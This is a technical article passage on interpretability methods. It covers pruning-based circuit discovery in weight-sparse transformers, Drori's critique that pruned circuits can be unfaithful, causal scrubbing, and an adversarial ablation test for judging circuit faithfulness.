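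They tested 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. To find a circuit, they gave each node i, such as a neuron or one channel of an attention head, an adjustable number τᵢ. The node stays if τᵢ is positive. Otherwise its activation becomes its average over the training data. They adjusted all these numbers together to

minimise task loss + k · (number of nodes kept)

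where k sets the penalty for each node. A switch from 0 to 1 has no useful gradient, so they used the gradient of a smooth curve in its place. They then chose the number of nodes that gave a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a typical probability of 86% for the right token. Finally, they fitted a scale and an offset to the pruned model's logits, and they say it is unclear whether this step is justified in general.

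The circuits have about one sixteenth as many connections as those from dense models that predict code equally well. After some manual cleaning, the circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another distinguishes double from single. An attention head later finds the mark and copies its type to the end of the string.

The best evidence for one of the circuits comes from predicting a new error in the full model, rather than from ablation. To decide how many brackets to close, the model averages a signal for open brackets over all the tokens so far. Gao and colleagues predicted that a long list would dilute this average and make the model close too few brackets. The unpruned model made this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. The prediction would probably have failed if the circuit had merely adapted to the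 replacement values.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense ones of the same ability. Gao and colleagues also trained sparse models alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate between their activations. When they changed a node for the type of quotation mark in the sparse model and translated the change to the dense model, the dense model became more likely to choose the other mark. They call these results preliminary.

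### The case for mean ablation and the case against the circuits

Mean ablation, which replaces each excluded node's activation with its average, can put a model in an abnormal state. Gao and colleagues argue that this matters only if the circuit depends on the excluded nodes, and that an abnormal state should then harm performance much more often than help it. Mean ablation might therefore make circuits look too large, but would rarely make a bad circuit look good. To guard against circuits that miss important variation, they also removed each circuit from the full model and found that performance collapsed.

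They preferred average activations to activations from a paired prompt because patching from a paired prompt doesn't reveal the parts of the circuit that handle what both prompts share. In one task, the model has to track whether a variable holds a set or a string. The variable's name differs between pairs but is the same within each pair, so patching would leave out the part of the circuit that copies the name.

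Pruning searches through many combinations of replacements for one that gives the right answer, so it can find the rare combinations that help. The argument that abnormal states usually do harm is more reasonable for replacements chosen without regard to the result. *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) showed that pruning can find these helpful combinations. Drori trained two-layer weight-sparse models on simple stories and confirmed that they usually had smaller circuits than a dense model. The circuits looked interpretable but failed several checks.

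One check used a nonsense task in which the circuit had to predict "when" after "when rita went to the woods," and "is" after the same words with a man's name. The model had no reason to have learned this rule, yet pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was over 95% accurate. Pruning had in effect created a new behaviour by selectively removing parts of the model. The ordinary task of choosing "she" or "he" took about 10 nodes.

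Other circuits performed real tasks, but differently from the full model. In the full model, one attention head attended strongly from the last token to the name. The pruned circuit kept none of the nodes that control where this head attends, so the head attended equally to every token. The circuit still worked because its value nodes were nearly inactive on everything except names. In another circuit, a node's activation at the last token depended on whether the first person named was male or female, but in the full model it did not. Comparing activations before and after pruning reveals such changes, as it did in the four-neuron SiLU network.

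Drori also tested the circuits on new prompts. In prompts such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged", the right continuation is "him", the pronoun for the first person. All the prompts used for pruning named one man and one woman, so choosing the pronoun opposite to the second person's gender worked just as well. Of 100 pruning runs with different random starting points, 77 reached the required loss, but many of the resulting circuits gave almost no probability to the right pronoun when both people had the same gender. The full model chose correctly on 81% of such prompts, so it could not have been using the same rule.

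Normalisation explains part of the problem. Pruning shrinks the residual stream, so the final normalisation enlarges the small contribution that remains. When Drori held the normalisation scales at their original values, the circuits needed many more nodes. They also generalised better to people of the same gender in the larger of two models, but worse in the smaller one.

These experiments used zeros rather than averages because zeros usually gave smaller circuits in Drori's models. Drori acknowledges that averages might have given more faithful circuits, but these would have needed about 100 nodes for a task as simple as choosing a pronoun. One commenter on the post praised the evidence that nodes change roles, but reported generally finding smaller circuits with averages. The critique is therefore strong evidence that a small circuit with a low loss can be wrong, but weaker evidence about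 Gao and colleagues' particular circuits.

Drori objects to the pruning method, not to sparse weights. One alternative to pruning for a single task is to examine individual weights over the full training distribution, as *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* (2026) does, because a component may have different functions on different kinds of text.

### Causal scrubbing

Gao and colleagues say that full confidence in their circuits would require some form of causal scrubbing, a test that Chan and colleagues proposed in 2022. It checks what an explanation claims about each part, as well as whether the output survives. For the circuit that closes quotation marks, the test would go as follows:

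1. State what each kept node represents. One neuron, for example, is supposed to encode only whether the opening mark is single or double.
2. Run the model on a prompt with a double mark, but give this neuron its activation from another prompt with a double mark.
3. Give every excluded node an activation from unrelated text.
4. Repeat this for many prompts and check whether the model still chooses the right mark.

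The swap in the second step should not reduce performance if the neuron encodes only the type of mark, but it will if the neuron also encodes other information that the circuit uses. The third step is stricter than mean ablation because the excluded nodes keep their ordinary variation.

Causal scrubbing should catch the node that changed roles in Drori's experiment. The explanation would be that the node encodes the gender of the first person named, so the researcher would replace the node's activation with one from an ordinary run on another prompt where the first person has the same gender. In ordinary runs, the node's activation at the last token doesn't depend on that person's gender, so the swap would remove the signal that the pruned circuit relied on.

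The test can also reject a circuit because its description is too coarse. Gao and colleagues found attention nodes whose activations grow steadily through a text, so that heads attend more to recent tokens. "Marks recent tokens" is a reasonable description of such a node, but swapping its values between two fairly recent positions would change which token gets more attention. To pass the test, the explanation would have to include the exact size of the activation.

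Replacing the excluded nodes' activations can also cause false rejections through spoofing. Two nodes that always cancel each other may stop doing so if their replacement activations come from different texts. Taking both activations from the same text avoids this, although they may still conflict with those of the kept nodes.

The circuits of Gao and colleagues did not fully pass causal scrubbing. Nodes that supposedly had the same meaning were interchangeable in some tasks but not in others. Drori also thinks the test may be too strict, so a failure alone does not show which part of an explanation is wrong.

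### Letting an adversary choose what to ablate

A comment on Drori's post proposed another test, based on work that splits a model's weights into simpler parts. In a large model, a search can select excluded parts whose effects cancel in just the way that produces the desired answer. Ablating all of them at once hides this, but ablating only some of them reveals it. The test therefore has three steps:

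1. Choose the nodes to keep.
2. Let an optimisation method, the adversary, decide which of the other nodes to ablate and which to leave running, so as to make the loss as high as possible.
3. Accept the circuit only if the loss stays low.

Suppose the kept nodes add 4 to the logit difference and two excluded nodes add 3 and −3. The full model and the circuit both total 4, so the circuit gets a perfect faithfulness score. An adversary that ablates only the node adding 3 lowers the total to 1. If both excluded nodes had added nothing, ablating either or both would not have changed the result. The same comment argues that this test removes the need to freeze the normalisation scales, since the adversary can leave many excluded nodes in place.

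The subset test of Wang, Variengien and colleagues also searches for parts whose removal is damaging, but it removes them from inside the circuit rather than outside it. *An Evaluation of Circuit Evaluation Metrics* points out that the subset test includes the ordinary faithfulness test as the special case where the subset is empty. A circuit can therefore fail the subset test because of an unnecessary node that hurts performance, even though the test is meant to find missing nodes. The adversarial test keeps the circuit fixed, so a failure points to the excluded nodes.

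An unrestricted adversary can break good circuits by exploiting noise. Suppose 1,000 excluded nodes each add 0.01 or −0.01 to the logit difference, at random on every prompt. Ablating all of them typically changes the logit difference by only about 0.3, but an adversary that ablates only the positive ones, about half, lowers it by about 5.

The proposed fix is to make the adversary choose one set of nodes for a whole batch of prompts. With 100 prompts, each node's average contribution shrinks to about 0.001, and the adversary's best choice lowers the average logit difference by only about 0.4. The comment does not measure how often this version rejects good circuits.

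The restriction does not help when parts outside the circuit cancel each other in the same way on every prompt, as when a later component always erases what an earlier one wrote. The adversary can ablate only the later component, and the circuit then fails the test. It should fail if it is meant to describe everything the model computes, but not if it only has to explain the output.
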